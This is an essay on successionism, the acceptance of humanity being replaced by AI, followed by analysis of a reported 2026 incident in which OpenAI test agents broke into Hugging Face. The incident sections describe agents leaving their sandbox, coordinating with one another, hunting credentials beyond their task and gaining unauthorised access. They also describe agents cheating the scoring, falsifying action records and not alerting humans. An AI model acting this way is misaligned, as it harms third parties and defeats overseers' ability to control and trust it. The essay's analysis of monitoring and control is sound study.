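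Some others at the symposium hoped to keep humanity going in an improved form, with longer lives and better brains. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive the transition. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine "on the cosmic level" if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would therefore live on in some sense.

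That is the clearest statement of acceptance from inside an AI company, but it is a single remark made over drinks by a man Samuel had agreed not to name. Others therefore cannot ask him whether he meant it or what work he does.

### How many there are, and how much influence they have

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that some AI researchers think humans should get out of the way of AI. "The number of people who hold that belief is small," he said, but they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier may well be right, since he knows many people in the industry, but he is also an outspoken critic of it, and Landymore reports no names or figures from him.

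Other estimates are no more reliable. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten says, without giving a source, that "5-10% of people in AI development" would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humans. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay by a critic, claims that a large fraction of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI. This is the author's impression, and it applies only to AI that shares human values.

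Samuel thinks successionism is becoming highly influential and is no longer a fringe view. She notes that the New York symposium drew people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But some people who attend such events disagree with successionism. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was right, successionism is still a minority view elsewhere.

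He has also interviewed many people about worthy successors for his own series. One guest was Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment. Faggella titled that episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, which suggests something quite different from machines that push humanity aside. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, Faggella claimed that the guests at another gathering, in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion, though as the organiser he had an obvious reason to make the guest list sound impressive.

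Even a room full of people who would welcome being replaced by AI would be weak evidence of how common that view is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading AI companies employ 20,000 people, of whom 1 per cent would welcome replacement and the rest would not. Those 200 people could fill several symposia.

More people may welcome being replaced by AI than say so publicly, because the view is taboo. Faggella says that people at the big AI companies know AGI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it. If he is right, some of them may be hiding their approval, though others may dread that outcome.

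Samuel's evidence that people with this view have political power is also indirect. She notes that some of the technology investors who admire e/acc are close to the Trump administration and want to found cities or space colonies outside democratic control. But people who want to live in such places presumably want to survive, so these plans don't show that they would welcome being replaced. None of the clear statements of acceptance comes from someone who now runs a leading AI company. Page no longer runs Google, and Sutton's influence comes mainly from his reputation as a scientist.

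### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit suggests that successionism appeals to people partly because it relieves a painful tension. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. It is also uncomfortable to think that AI may make human achievements seem pointless or might kill everyone, and people dislike being on the losing side of history. Most people have also learned that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings about AI.

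The belief that AI is our rightful heir removes all of this, because it lets people see the builder as a hero, the future as good, and the loss of humanity as progress. Kulveit thinks people assemble such beliefs from ideas that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism, and the hope that our children will surpass us. AI systems might spread these ideas too, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can persuade some users to protect it. Kulveit adds that companies work against this by training their systems to seem harmless and often to deny being conscious.

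Kulveit acknowledges that people who build AI have easier ways to feel better. They can decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build AI before bad people do. His account therefore explains why builders would want a comforting belief, but it explains less well why a few of them choose to welcome being replaced by AI.

One commenter doubted that most successionists ever felt the fear or sadness that the belief is supposed to relieve. Perhaps they assume that progress is good and never take the dangers seriously. History offers some support for this, because Moravec was already calling intelligent machines our children in 1988, when nobody was close to building a dangerous one. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why an old idea is spreading now, not who first thought of it. If he is right, successionism should be more common among people who build AI than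 among people who understand it equally well but work on something else, though nobody seems to have checked whether it is.

Another commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise your opponents before you answer their arguments, and thought that one could write a very similar essay about AI safety. That seems right, because people who believe that AI threatens everyone and that only a few have noticed can also see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. Kulveit said he had overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom and had made notes for an essay about it.

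Explaining why a belief is attractive can weaken one kind of evidence for it, but does not show that it is false or affect the arguments themselves. If clever people would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it should count for little. The same goes for belief in doom. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, although he thinks it false and dangerous and gives his reasons in an appendix. One is that people often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, and then treat it as support for whichever succession happens to be coming.

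### The humanist answer, and the replies to it

Samuel thinks successionists are answering a real question about what we want our species to become, and that their opponents need a better answer than disgust. Pope Leo XIV gave one in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Letters from Leo's *‘The Grand Humbling’* describes as the first modern papal document mainly about AI. He wrote that we have a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel finds this insufficient because humans have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which changed the shape of our jaws. She wants a new humanism that can help us decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse.

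The philosopher Shannon Vallor, a humanist, accepts part of the criticism. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she tells Samuel that humanists used to exaggerate how special humans are, for instance by imagining that animals had no feelings. But she thinks contempt for humanity is a symptom of a lonely and tired society, and that some people mistake it for enlightenment. Like Kulveit's explanation, this may explain why people hold the view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor makes a more direct objection, arguing that calling AI "superhuman" quietly leaves out what matters most about being human. If she is right, being better than humans at many tasks would not make an AI a better successor.

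Humanists disagree about whether to oppose transhumanism as well as antihumanism. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, rejects both the wish for humanity to step aside and the wish for it to become godlike, because both treat present-day people as something to leave behind. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Someone who wants to live for a thousand years does seem to be on humanity's side, unlike someone who would be content with our extinction.

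In reply to critics, Sutton warns against feeling entitled, as though being here first gave us the right to have the future go our way. But the wish not to be killed or pushed aside is hardly entitlement. He also says we can choose whether to see AI as our offspring or as strangers, but calling an AI our child would not change how it treated us. Faggella's jibe about chromosomes does not apply to most of his opponents either. The Pope is defending human dignity rather than DNA, and Samuel expects our descendants to look very different from us in a million years.

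Some people who are sympathetic to AI successors also want humanity to continue. One commenter replied to Kulveit that successionism could still preserve humanity, and that the real task was to shape our position as the less capable partner. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, Sanz de la Fuente cautiously defends using AI to enhance people and even to create a posthuman species, while taking the Pope's concern for human dignity seriously. She also reports the Pope's view that AI has no feelings or experiences. If that remained true of all AI, Faggella's flame would go out with us, and even he would have reason to keep humans in charge.

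The public argument seems to have moved little since June 2026, when the podcaster Sean Illing and Samuel discussed successionism as a belief that borrows old religious ideas of salvation. One contributor to the discussion of *Alignment and succession* suggests how both sides might get some of what they want, using the example of an engineered forest with trees that are easy to climb, fireflies to light the paths and no mosquitoes. The contributor would love such a forest to exist, but would not want it to replace all other forests.

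## How the AI incidents of 2026 bear on each position

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. The attack weakens several common reasons for thinking AI will not take over. It provides much less evidence about whether AI could defeat humanity, and almost none about whether that would be bad.

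### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of text, and its instructions made clear that other methods would not count. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete through the specified weakness, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

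OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. Some agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring worked. Most already had the secret string through cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test did not, so they could have got full marks by submitting the string. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted to find answers or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

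The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Which reasons for disbelief the attack weakens

Disbelievers such as Pinker and LeCun argue that a machine has only the goals its makers give it. But nobody gave these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun answers that the agents did what their designers built them to do. He is right in that they were trying to pass a test. But if an AI will break into a company to pass a test, knowing the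 goal its makers gave it is not enough to predict what it will do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that training had unintentionally reinforced similar kinds of cheating.

Others expect AI to stay where people put it. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to control AI partly by limiting its access. But they also recommend monitoring, and OpenAI was not running its monitors for the agents' reasoning on these tests. The attack is better evidence that companies will fail to use the available controls than that the controls don't work.

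OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. Even that might not be enough when many agents run at once. If, to use invented figures, 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. Ten could still matter, because a single agent started the main message board.

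People did notice what was happening, but mostly too late. The two reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team investigates an outage, and its repairs later wipe the message board |
| 8 July | Agents in new tests set up another board |
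| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face login details on the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. But the attack had already lost most of its force. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected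 outside process probably shut them down, so people cannot take all the credit for stopping the attack.

LeCun can still point out that the failure came early and that people could still fix it, as he expects. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that the agents misbehaved in testing, before anyone had given them an important job. But they expect testing to catch bad behaviour before it does damage, and here the test itself harmed another company.

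The attack also bears on the hope that good AI will stop bad AI. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of some data because it thought this was social engineering. None alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered doing so. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

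LeCun has in mind machines built specially to fight rogue AI, so this was not a fair test of his idea. It does suggest that such machines would have to be good at resisting persuasion by other AI. The investigators faced a similar problem. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

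### Whether AI seeks power, and whether it could win

The case for concern requires only that AI find power useful, and these agents treated access as useful. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the investigators classified, 66 showed a broader interest in login details or shared infrastructure. OpenAI says some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever access might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but wanting access to pass a test is very different from trying to control people permanently. At least one of the leading agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it looked unlikely to help.

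The agents also did not behave as if their own survival was especially important. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because switching off one agent achieves much less when hundreds of others are working towards the same goal. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off because nobody else will fetch the coffee, but an agent in such a group can leave the work to the others.

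A takeover would probably also require AI to deceive people. These agents worked hard to fool the scoring program, and some falsified parts of the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from humans. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report mentions every important removal.

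Amodei considers the attack an early form of loss of control. He thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and worries that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". Others see an ordinary security failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames leaks in the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which companies run AI. Security experts told Hall that the incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic (*AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

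Both readings can be partly right. Flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out, but not why so many of them were looking for a way out. The important disagreement is about whether such attacks will become rarer as AI improves. If poor security was the main problem, better isolation and monitoring should make them rarer. But if Amodei is right, more capable agents may find new flaws faster than people can fix them. One attack cannot settle this, but several years of records could, if they also show how many agents were running.

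Even on Amodei's reading, the agents were a long way from being able to take over. They depended on OpenAI to run them, and OpenAI could end the tests. To take over, an AI would need somewhere to run where nobody could switch it off, and it would have to keep running after governments and companies found out about it.

### Timing, priorities and value

People who doubt the timing have more reason to change their minds if they thought AI could not yet act for long without supervision. Amodei says that in 2023, when people first proposed a pause, AI could not act coherently in the world at all. Three years later, hundreds of agents divided work among themselves and kept going for days. But someone who will worry only when AI has better judgement than people can point out that the agents spent those days on an attack that did not raise their scores.

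The attack is also relevant to fatalists and to people who give the risk low priority because they doubt that money would reduce it. OpenAI's estimates suggest that fairly ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal, at least with present AI.

The attack matters much less to people who would accept a takeover or would not mind extinction, because an AI's ability to escape from a sandbox has no bearing on whether people who are never born miss out on anything or whether machines can be conscious.

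Some accepters may even like what they read about the agents. One agent, on finding the message board, reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Many agents also helped others to their own disadvantage. But AI that has learned from human writing can produce excited sentences without feeling excited. The agents were also much more considerate to one another than to Hugging Face. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will govern humans kindly, because humans would be in Hugging Face's position.

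### Who changed their minds

The attack seems to have made worried people more outspoken, but there is little sign that it changed any prominent disbeliever's mind. Changes in a company's policy are easier to see than changes in its leaders' beliefs. Leaders may slow down because they fear a lawsuit, or keep going because they fear their rivals.

After the attack, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the number at about 1,337 and says the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders. The letter asked for the means to slow down, so someone could sign it without wanting to slow down yet.

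On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In October he told New York's city council that a similar attack was likely to happen again with much more powerful AI, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

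Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Some people took this for marketing before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. That explanation fits Coxon badly, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares.

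Estimates like Hubinger's, of more than 10 per cent, were not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and that a year earlier Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The main change was that more people heard them. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days.

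Amodei gives the clearest account of changing his mind. He thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must now slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He was already worried, so what he changed his mind about was how to respond. Anthropic also changed its policy, promising outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have.

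In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political writer Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares. This is a good reason not to let the industry regulate itself, but it does not show that Amodei is insincere. Someone who thinks rivals would carry on anyway could believe the danger is real and still want to lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the evaluators had started work by November. He proposes a law that would include testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

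OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it improved security. It may have acted out of fear of what its models could do, but it also had legal reasons to be careful, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before knowing who was responsible. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

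Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone could say this whether they believe a takeover is impossible or believe it is likely but would rather America take the risk before China does.

LeCun did not change his position. In an interview published on 1 October, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He worries more that large AI companies will use regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. He also says that better security could have prevented the attack. He is probably right, but his confidence depends on companies putting that security in place before they need it, and OpenAI had not done so.
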